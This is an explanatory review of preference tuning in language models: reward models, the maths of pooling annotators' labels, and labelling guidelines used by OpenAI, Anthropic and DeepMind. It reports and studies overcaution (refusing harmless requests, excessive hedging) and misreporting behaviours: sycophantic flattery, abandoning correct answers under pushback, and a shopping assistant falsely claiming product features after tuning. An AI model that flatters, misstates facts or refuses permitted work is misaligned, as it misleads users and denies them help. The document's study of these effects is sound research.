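# Labelling guidelines, diverse annotators and behaviour monitoring as remedies for the harms of preference tuning

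## How preference tuning works and what goes wrong

Preference tuning trains a language model on judgements about which of its answers are better. A developer first pretrains the model to predict the next word across a large body of text, usually fine-tunes it on example conversations that show how an assistant should reply (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), and then trains it on comparisons between answers. The best-known form of preference tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Annotators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

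Preference tuning spares developers from defining a good answer, since people can often recognise one without being able to say what makes it good. But annotators' choices also carry their tastes, habits and mistakes into the model. Chat models tuned this way can flatter users, refuse harmless requests or favour the annotators' values. The three main remedies are written labelling guidelines, more varied pools of annotators, and monitoring of how the tuned model behaves with real users.

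### From two answers to a tuned model

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) uses a question about the health benefits of regular exercise to show how answers can differ more in manner than in substance. Answer A says that exercise helps the heart, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. Answer B compliments the user on an insightful question and says enthusiastically how well exercise and health go together. An annotator reads both answers and picks one. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired 40 contractors based on a screening test, and they ranked the model's answers to about 33,000 prompts.

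A second model, the reward model, then learns to predict such choices. It takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, the reward. The usual link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

A and B are two answers to the same prompt, r(A) and r(B) are the scores the reward model gives them, and P is the predicted probability that an annotator picks A. The sigmoid function, sigmoid(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), turns any difference in score into a number between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a one-point lead for A gives 0.73 and a three-point lead gives 0.95. Training adjusts the reward model until the formula assigns high probability to the choices annotators made. If the annotator picked the flattering answer B, training raises r(B) relative to r(A) and tends to raise the scores of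 similar answers to other questions too.

The formula depends only on the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change its predictions. It also uses the same r for every annotator. If 60 out of 100 annotators choose A, the best-fitting r scores A about 0.4 points above the alternative, whether the other 40 hold opposite values or all 100 were close to indifferent.

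In the last step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them without further human judgement, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) starts from the ideal balance between reward and penalty, in which an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β measures how hard the training pushes towards reward. If one answer scores a point higher than another, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of 2.7 when β is 1 and 20 when β is 3. A slight preference among annotators can therefore make the model strongly favour the answers they prefer.

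Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the chosen and rejected answers. The rise in an answer's log-probability since the start of tuning serves as the reward. AI feedback replaces the annotator with a language model, and some recipes use no judge at all. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examines OLMo 3, an open model tuned on both kinds of data. GPT-4.1 judged 125,000 of the pairs. For another 125,000, the developers used a large model's answer as the chosen one and a small model's answer as the rejected one.

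### The harms

Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of truth or of their own interests. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 11 chat models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had voted that the writer was in the wrong in every post, but on average the models said the writer was not in the wrong in 51% of cases.

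Over-refusal occurs when a model declines requests that the developer's rules allow. For example, a model asked how to kill a frozen process on a Linux computer might refuse because of the word "kill", or answer and then add a paragraph on the responsible use of computers. If annotators are told to favour harmless answers but not how much caution is too much, they can teach the model both to refuse and to moralise by picking the more careful answer every time.

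Preference tuning can also favour answers that seem better than they are. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied a shopping assistant built on Llama-3-8b, before and after RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction. When the assistant had no information on whether a product had the feature the customer wanted, it claimed that the product did in 20.9% of cases before the tuning and 84.5% after. When it had information that the feature was missing, the rate of false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. Estimates of the model's internal beliefs suggest that its statements had become less tied to those beliefs, and that it was no more confused about the facts than before. Padding can also make an answer seem better. The preference models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested scored a padded answer above a concise one about 60% of the time.

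Finally, answers can favour the values of some groups. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure aligned GPT-3 with a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and not with "human values" in any broader sense. If a user asks whether to move an ageing parent into a care home, annotators may prefer an answer that stresses the user's independence if such a move is ordinary where they come from, or one that stresses duty if it is considered shameful there. Users everywhere then get answers shaped by the values of whichever group supplied most of the labels.

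### How much sycophancy comes from preference tuning

Researchers long attributed sycophancy to preference tuning because people like agreement, so a model trained on their approval learns to agree. Several studies from 2026 tested this explanation by measuring open models at successive stages of training, and their results suggest it is too simple.

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) put multiple-choice questions to 13 checkpoints (saved copies of a model at different points in its training) from five model families. They distinguished deference to a claim in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is B", from capitulation, in which the model gives a correct answer but drops it when the user objects. They also measured how firmly each model held its answer, because a claim changes the answer only if its effect is larger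 than the answer's initial lead.

Every base model, meaning a model fresh from pretraining, already gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger with a record of mistakes. Across ten such comparisons, five model families and four question sets, base models and the finished models trained from them gave more weight to the same source in 196 of 200 cases. However, base models mostly kept their answers when the user said only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", while every later checkpoint abandoned its answers more often than its base model did, at each level of firmness in the user's objection. This increase in capitulation was already present after SFT, before any preference tuning. DPO then reduced capitulation in the Tülu 3 family and increased it in OLMo 2.

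Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using three other tests on three open models. The scores below, from their results, are the percentages of responses that were sycophantic immediately before and immediately after preference tuning.

| Model | Dropping a correct answer under rebuttal | Agreeing with the user's stated opinion | Flattering the user in personal advice |
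|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 53.4 → 48.0 | 91.8 → 91.8 | 76.6 → 74.2 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 60.5 → 63.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 83.9 → 87.9 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 50.9 → 45.1 | 84.8 → 92.0 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

Preference tuning raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. In every case the SFT checkpoint already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy found after preference tuning. Human preferences may still be partly responsible. In all three families, the chosen answers in the preference data lay further along an internal "sycophancy direction" than the rejected ones, so the data did favour sycophancy. Much of the SFT data also came from commercial models that had themselves gone through preference tuning, so some of the sycophancy at the SFT stage may come from the preferences used to tune those earlier models.

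Blank and colleagues found a much larger effect in one of the same models. They asked OLMo 3 factual questions, had the user push back in eleven wordings, and counted how often the model abandoned a correct answer. The rate was 12% after SFT and 32% after DPO, yet the preference data contained no overt examples of this behaviour. They traced most of the rise to the pairs without a judge, where the large model that wrote the chosen answers was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small model that wrote the rejected ones. Training on those pairs alone gave a rate of 35%, and swapping their labels gave 0.6%. Annotators' liking for flattery can't explain this result, because nobody judged those pairs. In Tülu 3, whose developers built the preference data differently, the official DPO stage lowered the rate slightly.

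*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) is the widest survey, covering 741 checkpoints from 30 model lineages. Huang and Cai wrote a moral verdict into the model's side of the conversation and then had the user challenge it. In most lineages, models yielded even before any post-training, and later stages moved the average up or down, typically by about 11 percentage points. This appears to conflict with Yao and colleagues' finding that base models rarely capitulate. The planted verdict may explain the difference, since a model may be less likely to defend it than an answer it generated itself.

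Huang and Cai also asked which questions a model yields on under pressure, and here post-training mattered much more. For Tülu 3 8B, they predicted these questions from the finished model's behaviour without pressure, then measured how much of the remaining error other models could remove. The checkpoint after preference tuning removed 85%, while a sister model from the same base removed only 19%. These results don't show that DPO alone made the difference, because a checkpoint close to the end of training should resemble the finished model anyway, and in one OLMo 3 model the SFT checkpoint already predicted nearly as much as the DPO checkpoint.

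*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides strong evidence against blaming pretraining. It tested five model families with seven kinds of misleading cue. In four of the families, the base model switched from a right answer to the suggested wrong one only 0.2% to 4% as many times as the finished model did. However, these figures compare counts, and a base model that gets fewer questions right has fewer right answers to switch from. Because the comparison is between base and finished models, it also can't separate the effects of SFT from those of preference tuning. The exception was Qwen2.5, which switched more often as a base model than as a finished one. Its developers had used earlier chat models to filter and write part of its pretraining text, so this may be another case of a model inheriting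 the tendency from its training data.

Analysis by Shapira and colleagues suggests that preference tuning increases sycophancy when the reward model scores agreeing answers higher than correcting ones, and reduces it when correcting answers score higher. They took questions in which the user states a false belief, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. When the researchers then picked the highest-scoring of several answers, sycophancy increased on those prompts and decreased on the rest.

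This evidence suggests that preference tuning is one of several sources of sycophancy, and that it can increase or reduce sycophancy depending on the training recipe. The evidence comes from open models, most of them small. Outsiders cannot run the same tests on the leading companies' chat models because the intermediate checkpoints are not public.

### Where the three measures act, and what counts as success

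Developers write labelling guidelines before labelling starts. The guidelines can state, for instance, that a correct answer is better than a pleasant one, or which requests the model should refuse. When the guidelines don't cover a case, annotators fall back on their own habits. Some OpenAI annotators, for example, favoured answers with a US suicide hotline number for users who might live anywhere. Recruiting a more varied pool of annotators changes whose habits and values enter the data. After training, developers can monitor the model for unwanted behaviour in real use and correct or withdraw it, as OpenAI did with a flattering ChatGPT update in April 2025.

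Labelling guidelines and annotator recruitment can also affect SFT when people write the example answers, as contractors did for InstructGPT. Neither remedy applies to data made without annotators, such as the unjudged half of OLMo 3's data. Where an AI does the judging, a developer can still give it written rules.

Studies of these remedies measure success differently. Some report agreement among annotators, which is a property of the labels. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *Position*, cite an analysis of two public preference datasets in which annotators disagreed on more than 30% of items and pure error accounted for less than a quarter of the disagreements. Better instructions can remove misreadings and careless clicks. They can also lead people with different values to choose the same label, but they cannot make them prefer the same answer. Agreement also does not show that the label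 is right, since all the annotators can be swayed by the same flattering reply.

Other studies report reward models that predict human choices more accurately. Bharadwaj and colleagues wrote pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, such as jargon or vagueness, and found that the preference models they tested contradicted the majority of three human judges in 39.4% of cases. Extra training on corrected examples reduced this to 32.5%. But a reward model that matches its annotators perfectly will also reproduce their errors, and a language model can still learn to produce answers that score well for reasons no annotator had in mind.

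Greater agreement among annotators and a more accurate reward model don't necessarily reduce harm to users, and can increase it. Cheng and colleagues ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, one with invented quarrels and one in which people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Participants rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality. Those answers also left them surer that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends, by 28% in the invented quarrels and 10% in the real ones. If these participants had been annotators, the tuned model would have learned to flatter, even if they had all agreed and a reward model had predicted their ratings without error. The researchers found the harm only because they also asked people what they meant to do about the quarrel.

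## What theory says about pooling many people's labels

Pooling labels from many annotators cancels out random quirks. It doesn't cancel out a lean that most annotators share, which tuning can then amplify.

### A shared lean survives averaging

Suppose every annotator picks a flattering answer over a plain one 55% of the time. With n labels, the measured share typically differs from 55% by √(0.55 × 0.45 / n). That is 16 percentage points for 10 labels, so the plain answer often wins by chance, but only 1.6 points for 1,000 labels and 0.16 for 100,000. More labels give a more precise estimate of how often annotators prefer the flattering answer, but they don't measure whether flattery is good for the user.

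Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply this distinction to annotators' working conditions. Stress that comes and goes independently in each annotator adds noise that averages out. If long exposure to distressing material pushes many annotators' choices in the same direction, pooling doesn't remove the shift. Correlated labels also add less information. If any two labels have a correlation of 0.01, 1,000 of them estimate the share only about as precisely as 91 independent labels. The paper proposes a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, so it doesn't show how large such shifts are. Unstable judgements may not cancel out either, since *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that inconsistent annotators judged harm more leniently than consistent ones.

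To see what tuning does with a 55% lean, we need the penalty that keeps the model near its starting point. RLHF looks for the model that maximises

average reward − λ × KL(new model, old model)

The KL divergence is the average, over the new model's answers, of log(new probability / old probability). It is zero if nothing has changed and grows as the model drifts. The penalty weight λ sets the price of drift, and the β in Shapira and colleagues' formula is simply 1/λ. When there are only two possible answers, the best balance is

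log-odds of A after tuning = log-odds of A before + (r(A) − r(B)) / λ

If labels favour flattery 55% of the time, the reward gap is log(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. A model that starts out equally likely to give either answer then flatters 55% of the time when λ is 1, matching the annotators. When λ is 0.1, the gap is multiplied by ten, the odds of flattery become 7.4 to 1, and the model flatters 88% of the time. When λ is 0.05, it flatters 98% of the time.

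### A 70/30 split, step by step

Now suppose the annotators disagree, as they might on the care-home question, where answer A stresses independence and answer B stresses duty. One group, 70% of the pool, picks A 90% of the time. The other 30% pick A 5% of the time.

The share of all labels favouring A is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 64.5%. The reward gap would be log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 with the majority's labels alone, but is log(0.645/0.355) = 0.60 with everyone's. Adding the minority's labels removes almost three quarters of the gap, but A still scores higher.

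Tuning then removes most of the minority's influence. With equal starting odds and a penalty weight of 0.1, the log-odds of A become 0.60/0.1, or about 6. The tuned model therefore favours A by roughly 390 to 1 and gives that answer 99.7% of the time. The penalty is too weak to prevent this, because moving from an even mix to A every time raises the average reward by 0.30, while the KL divergence rises by log 2, or 0.69, which adds only 0.07 to the penalty.

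Some developers collect several labels per item and keep only the majority's choice. If three annotators drawn at random vote on each pair, A wins when at least two pick it, which happens with probability 0.645³ + 3 × 0.645² × 0.355 ≈ 71%. Keeping all three labels would leave A's share at 64.5%. Majority voting therefore discards part of the disagreement before the reward model is trained, and the gap grows to 0.90.

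Recruiting more people from the minority changes the result in an uneven way, as the same calculation shows for other pools.

| Minority's share of the pool | Labels favouring A | Reward gap | Tuned model gives A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 | over 99.9% |
| 30% | 64.5% | 0.60 | 99.7% |
| 40% | 56% | 0.24 | 92% |
| 45% | 52% | 0.07 | 67% |
| 50% | 47.5% | −0.10 | 27% |
| 60% | 39% | −0.45 | 1% |

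Raising the share of minority annotators from zero to 30% makes almost no difference to users, but raising it from 40% to 60% reverses the answer nearly everyone gets. With tuning this strong, a more varied pool mostly affects which group's preferred answer the model gives, and does very little for the other group.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) analyse this effect in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* and call its extreme form preference collapse. They stress that it occurs even when the reward model represents the annotators perfectly. The result also depends on the starting model. If that model gave A 10% of the time, a penalty weight of 1 would leave A at 17%, far below the 64.5% in the labels, while a weight of 0.1 would still push it to 98%. Xiao and colleagues caution against reading too much into the weight, because real reward models are imperfect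 and their scores can be on the wrong scale, which a weight other than 1 may partly correct.

### Pooling as an election

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when there are more than two answers, the standard method trains the reward model to rank them by Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to another randomly chosen answer. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly from a fixed list of answers, and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

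*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) illustrates the rule with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. Three rank blue first, then red, then green. If each person's preference in each pair counts as one win, red gets 7, blue 6 and green 2. Red wins overall, although three of the five people rank blue first. If green had not been an option, blue would have beaten red by three to two. The choice of candidate answers can therefore decide the outcome even when nobody's preferences change.

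Borda counts also reward tactical answers. If two of the three blue supporters pretend to prefer green to red, blue wins 6 to 5. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators who want to influence a model have the same incentive to misreport.

Siththaranjan and colleagues are mainly concerned that comparisons record which answer someone prefers but not how much it matters to them. In their example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. If 80% of customers lose one point of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grant and the other 20% gain 20 points, mentioning it helps by 3.2 points on average, yet 80% of the labels count against it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by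 average benefit from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. The standard method does recover it if people's deviations from the average follow the same distribution for every answer and are independent between answers. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet that condition because the grant matters a great deal to a few people and little to the rest.

Sometimes no set of scores fits the pooled labels. If three equally large groups rank three answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. To match these shares, each answer would have to score 0.69 above the next one in the cycle, which is impossible. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, show that a more detailed reward model doesn't solve the problem. A crude model may treat two of the answers as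 the same, which hides the cycle, while a finer model that distinguishes all three can't fit it. In their tests on three preference datasets, an intermediate level of detail often gave the best fit.

### What pooling can cost users

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, ask how badly a single reward model must serve a particular group. They compare the parameters of the pooled reward model with those of a model trained on the group alone, and prove that

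distance between them ≥ ε(1 − η) / 4D

Here η is the group's share of the labels, ε measures how far its preferences differ from everyone else's, and D is an upper limit on the size of the numbers that describe an answer (its features). A small and unusual group therefore faces the largest guaranteed mismatch. A second theorem shows that the mismatch extends to the tuned language model. Both theorems assume that the population divides into a fixed set of groups and that rewards are a weighted sum of an answer's features.

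Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result, but it is weaker than that name suggests. It rules out a perfect fit for a distinctive group but doesn't measure how much the group's members lose in practice. Their simulation gives a rough idea of that loss. GPT-4 played annotators from two groups in a ratio of 10 to 1, and the reward model predicted 72% of the majority's choices and 42% of the minority's, where random guessing would get about 50%.

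In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) leave minorities aside and ask whether pooling at least satisfies users on average. They define distortion as the highest average utility any permitted model could achieve divided by the tuned model's average utility, in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means that users may get as little as half the average utility they could have had. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and each user chooses between answers according to a personal Bradley-Terry model, in which a higher value of s makes the user more likely to pick the answer they value more. If one answer is worth 1 to the user and the other 0, the user picks the better one 73% of the time when s is 1 and 99.3% of the time when s is 5.

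If each user supplies a single comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s/2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

This comes to 1.08 when s is 1, 2.5 when s is 5 and 5.0 when s is 10. More reliable choices make the guarantee worse because they carry less information about intensity. Someone who nearly always picks the better answer does so whether it is slightly better or much better.

A small example shows where the loss comes from. Let s be 5, and suppose a fifth of users value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0. The other four fifths value the special answer at 0 and all others at 0.1. When the special answer is compared with another, the minority nearly always picks it and the majority picks it 38% of the time. Across the whole population, the labels for every pair of answers then split almost exactly 50-50, so no method can tell which answer is special. The special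 answer has an average utility of 0.20, and every other answer has 0.08. If there are many answers, a guess will almost certainly miss the special one and give users about 40% of the average utility they could have had.

RLHF doesn't reach this limit. With no restriction on drift, its guaranteed distortion when s is 5 lies between 2.5 and 6.4. With a restriction, distortion can grow exponentially with s. The proof of exponential growth relies on a case in which annotators mostly compare answers with one that the model rarely gives, and Gölz and colleagues leave open whether RLHF does as badly when the compared answers are typical of the model. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in their analysis. Nash learning, which skips the reward and looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix beats on average, achieves the best possible guarantee. It wouldn't help the minority in the care-home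 example, though, because A still beats B by 64.5% to 35.5%.

### When tuning amplifies flattery

The results so far concern disagreement among annotators, but Shapira and colleagues work out what happens when annotators share a bias toward answers that agree with the user. When a user states a false belief, sycophancy increases if and only if the average of e^(βr) is higher among the starting model's answers that agree with the user than among those that correct them.

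When β is small, training changes the model only slightly, and comparing the average rewards of agreeing and correcting answers is enough to predict which will become more common. When β is large, a few answers with very high rewards can determine the result. Suppose all correcting answers score 0.5, while 99% of agreeing answers score 0 and the remaining 1% score 3. Correcting answers have the higher average. If the model starts out agreeing half the time, a β of 1 reduces that to 42%, but a β of 3 raises it to 95%, because the rare answers that score 3 now outweigh all the others. A developer who tested only lightly tuned versions in this example would wrongly expect more tuning to reduce agreement.

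The size of the shift also depends on how likely the starting model is to agree. The shift is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is that initial probability, so a model that almost always corrects a given error changes little.

Shapira and colleagues trace the reward difference back to the labels. They take the log-odds that annotators prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one, then average over pairs of such answers. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the pooled choices correctly, a positive average means that agreeing answers earn higher rewards on average. Counting which answer wins each pair can suggest the opposite. For example, annotators might prefer an agreeing answer to each of nine ordinary corrections 55% of the time, but prefer an excellent tenth correction to it 95% of the time. The agreeing answer wins nine of the ten pairs, but its average log-odds are −0.11, so gentle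 tuning would reduce sycophancy. Under this theory, including some very good corrections among the candidate answers could reduce sycophancy even if the annotators stay the same.

They also derive a remedy, which subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief. They prove that the right penalty stops sycophancy from rising above its starting level while changing the tuned model as little as possible. Applying the penalty requires reliably detecting agreement, which is often implicit in how an answer frames the question. They did not test the remedy in training.

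### Alternatives to one pooled reward

MaxMin-RLHF trains the model for whichever group of annotators is worst off. It starts with several reward models, assigns each annotator to the one that best predicts that person's choices, retrains each model on its annotators' labels, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Each tuning step then raises the reward of the group whose reward is currently lowest. The method requires several labels from each annotator and a record of who gave them. Gölz and colleagues note that the groups cannot be found from one anonymous comparison per person.

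A deeper problem is that the labels don't determine which group is worst off. Only differences between Bradley-Terry scores matter, so the scores have no natural zero. In the care-home example (ignoring the small KL penalty), the MaxMin rule gives A 57% of the time if each group's less-liked answer counts as zero, but 43% of the time if each group's favourite does. The rule also ignores group size, so a tiny group with mistaken or harmful preferences gets as much protection as any other.

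Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each answer a range of scores instead of one. A wide range signals that annotators disagree or judge by different standards. Developers can inspect such answers or train the model to prefer answers whose low-end score is still acceptable. On data that mixed labels for helpfulness with labels for harmlessness, the reward model favoured the harmful answer on 25% of jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get around safety training. Using the low-end scores cut this to 13%.

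But a cautious method gives most weight to whoever likes an answer least, which could encourage over-refusal when some annotators object to any mention of a sensitive subject. The method also can't detect a bias that all annotators share, because it produces no disagreement. And the vote share for one pair of answers doesn't show whether annotators are divided or indifferent, so the method has to infer the spread of their preferences from many other comparisons.

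Xiao and colleagues would keep the pooled reward and change the penalty so that the tuned model reproduces the annotators' proportions. Users would then get answer A 64.5% of the time. This suits questions of taste, but on a factual question that 40% of annotators get wrong, the model would learn to be wrong 40% of the time.

Personalisation avoids the contest by giving different people different answers. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for it on the ground that no way of combining conflicting preferences is neutral. The personalisation method in Brodkey, Tamez and Roth's *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) achieves Gölz and colleagues' best possible distortion for every group at once, even when groups overlap, and needs only one comparison per user. If a group's members share a favourite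 answer that the model is free to give, the group's distortion approaches 1, which means no loss. On ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had a distortion of 1.08 with this method and 1.28 with Nash learning.

The method requires developers to collect or infer personal characteristics so that they know which groups a user belongs to, both in training and in use. It doesn't help if group membership is a poor predictor of what people want, and a user whose tastes differ from the group's would still get the group's answer. Personalisation may also make a chatbot more sycophantic if it learns from each user's own ratings. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because people who hold a false belief tend to favour answers that agree with it.

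### What the models leave out

Most of these proofs assume unlimited labels and perfect optimisation, and many treat one prompt at a time with a fixed list of answers. Real reward models must generalise from a limited set of labelled prompts to unlabelled ones, and errors in that step may matter more than the choice of voting rule. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) warns that differences between elections and preference tuning affect how far classic voting results apply. For example, the annotators "voting" on an answer are usually not the people who will receive it.

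Annotators comparing answers must also choose one when several are acceptable. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) examines what pooled labels measure in that case. The reward gap between two answers is zero both when each is unacceptable to half the annotators and when nearly everyone would be happy with either, though only the first case calls for care.

The distortion results rest on the stronger assumption that whatever people prefer is good for them. By that standard, a model that flattered all of Cheng and colleagues' participants could score perfectly, despite the harm the flattery did. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, discusses whether training should aim for average, group-specific, personalised or robust utility, but all four options start from people's preferences.

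These models also leave out labelling guidelines. They take each annotator's chance of picking an answer as given, but guidelines are meant to change that chance before the labels are pooled. If an instruction to put accuracy before pleasantness reduced the annotators' preference for flattery from 55% to 45%, the tuning that produced flattery 88% of the time would produce it 12% of the time.

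## What published labelling guidelines say and who applies them

How far a written instruction can shift annotators' choices depends on its wording, who applies it and how developers settle doubtful cases. The fullest public accounts of such instructions date from 2022 and cover OpenAI's InstructGPT, DeepMind's research chatbot Sparrow and an Anthropic assistant that preceded Claude. They are good evidence of what developers told annotators to do, but much weaker evidence of how closely annotators followed the instructions.

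### What annotators had to prefer

OpenAI told its annotators to put helpfulness to the user first when they labelled training data for the reward model, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first when they evaluated the finished models. Ouyang and colleagues write that they used the second order for evaluation "since this is what we really care about". Putting harmlessness first in training would have meant teaching the model to refuse some requests, and the researchers worried that it might then refuse innocuous ones too. They accepted a model that usually complied, even when the request could lead to harm.

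In its published instructions for the final evaluation, OpenAI told annotators that they should usually rank the more truthful and harmless answer higher. They should favour the more helpful answer if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes matter such as medical advice or a loan application. In borderline cases, they should ask which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help them.

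That last test is a poor guard against flattery, since Cheng and colleagues' participants rated flattering answers higher. The excerpt that Ouyang and colleagues printed has no direct warning against flattery, but it covers one form of sycophancy. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the answer should correct the false premise rather than say the matter is unclear. InstructGPT still sometimes answered as if a false premise were true. The researchers suspected that too few training prompts contained false premises. If so, better wording in the guidelines would not have helped on its own.

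Instructions can also lead a model to hedge too much. OpenAI told annotators to reward epistemic humility, meaning openness about what one doesn't know. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT listed many factors and several possible outcomes, although the pumpkin would very likely explode. Ouyang and colleagues suspected, but didn't test, that annotators had favoured hedged answers and that the reward model had learned to favour them too.

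The labelling form limited what the guidelines could achieve. Annotators scored each answer from 1 to 7 and ticked yes-or-no boxes, including one for answers that expressed a moral judgement. Then they ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. The reward model learned only from the rankings, so a tick in the box for moral judgement affected it only if the annotator also ranked the answer lower. OpenAI at first asked whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because annotators had to guess too much about how people would use the answer.

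Anthropic took a looser approach in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Crowdworkers chatted with the model and picked one of two answers at each turn. The researchers largely let them use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful, hoping that varied judgements would be as useful as a smaller dataset with stricter checks.

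In practice, Anthropic gave these crowdworkers a good deal of guidance. It told them that lying isn't helpful, that the assistant should help as a friend or an expert would, and that it should politely refuse highly inappropriate requests. It also gave worked examples, including one that discouraged both invented answers and needless refusals. If a user asked the price of a flight from Dallas to Atlanta, an exact fare was a terrible answer, because the model could not look it up. Saying "I can't help" was good, but it was better to admit the limitation, suggest a search engine and give a rough estimate.

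Anthropic also warned crowdworkers to be very suspicious of web links, since the model often made them up. Yet Bai and colleagues report that crowdworkers often preferred answers with links that didn't work. Some of those choices may predate the warning, but a dead link is one of the easiest falsehoods to detect. The researchers didn't expect crowdworkers to do much fact-checking.

To collect data on harmlessness, crowdworkers tried to provoke the model and then picked the more harmful of its two answers, which steered the conversation further towards harm. Bai and colleagues came to believe that this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they advised others to have annotators pick the better answer instead. This may be why the tuned model tended to respond as if it were confused. For example, when asked how to get rid of homeless people, it replied that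 it didn't understand the question.

DeepMind replaced broad questions with narrow ones. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) lists 23 rules for Sparrow, each short enough to make sense on its own. In one task, annotators picked the best of several answers. In another, they saw a single rule, tried to make Sparrow break it, and reported whether they had succeeded. OpenAI later put similarly narrow questions to an AI judge in its Rule Based Rewards method.

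Some of Sparrow's rules limit caution. The rule against financial advice, for example, adds that "it is ok to answer general questions about investment", and the medical and legal rules contain similar exceptions. No rule forbids flattery, although one forbids endorsing conspiracy theories and another forbids obviously false statements.

The rule-by-rule design also moves trade-offs from annotators to developers. OpenAI's annotators had to weigh helpfulness against harm in every ranking. For Sparrow, separate reward models predicted which answers people would prefer and which rules an answer would break. Without giving annotators a say in the weighting, DeepMind put the two kinds of score on a common scale and added the preference score to the average of the rule scores. If all 23 rules count equally, breaking one lowers the average only a twenty-third as much as breaking them all.

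### How developers chose and trained them

OpenAI selected annotators partly for agreeing with its researchers. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked answers and wrote replies to delicate prompts. The researchers set soft cutoffs of about 75% agreement with their own labels and an average score of 6 out of 7 for the written replies. They also asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge, because the law prevented OpenAI from hiring by demographic group. During the project, the researchers answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room and rewrote confusing instructions.

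Such screening can narrow the pool of annotators before labelling begins. If the researchers favour independence in the care-home example and the screening test consists of similar questions, annotators in the majority would agree with the researchers about 90% of the time and pass, while those in the minority would agree 5% of the time and fail. The developer would then train on the majority's labels alone, and the reward gap would be 2.20 instead of 0.60. A real test also includes questions with clearer answers, which would reduce the effect.

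Anthropic looked at the roughly 20 crowdworkers who had produced about 80% of its data and kept those whose conversations were varied and sophisticated, rather than filtering by agreement. It assumed that people who write well also judge well. When crowdworkers reviewed one another's choices, those who raised difficult topics often got lower agreement scores, so filtering by agreement could have removed the people who tested the model hardest. Anthropic discussed edge cases with its regular crowdworkers on the messaging service Slack, so they still heard its researchers' views.

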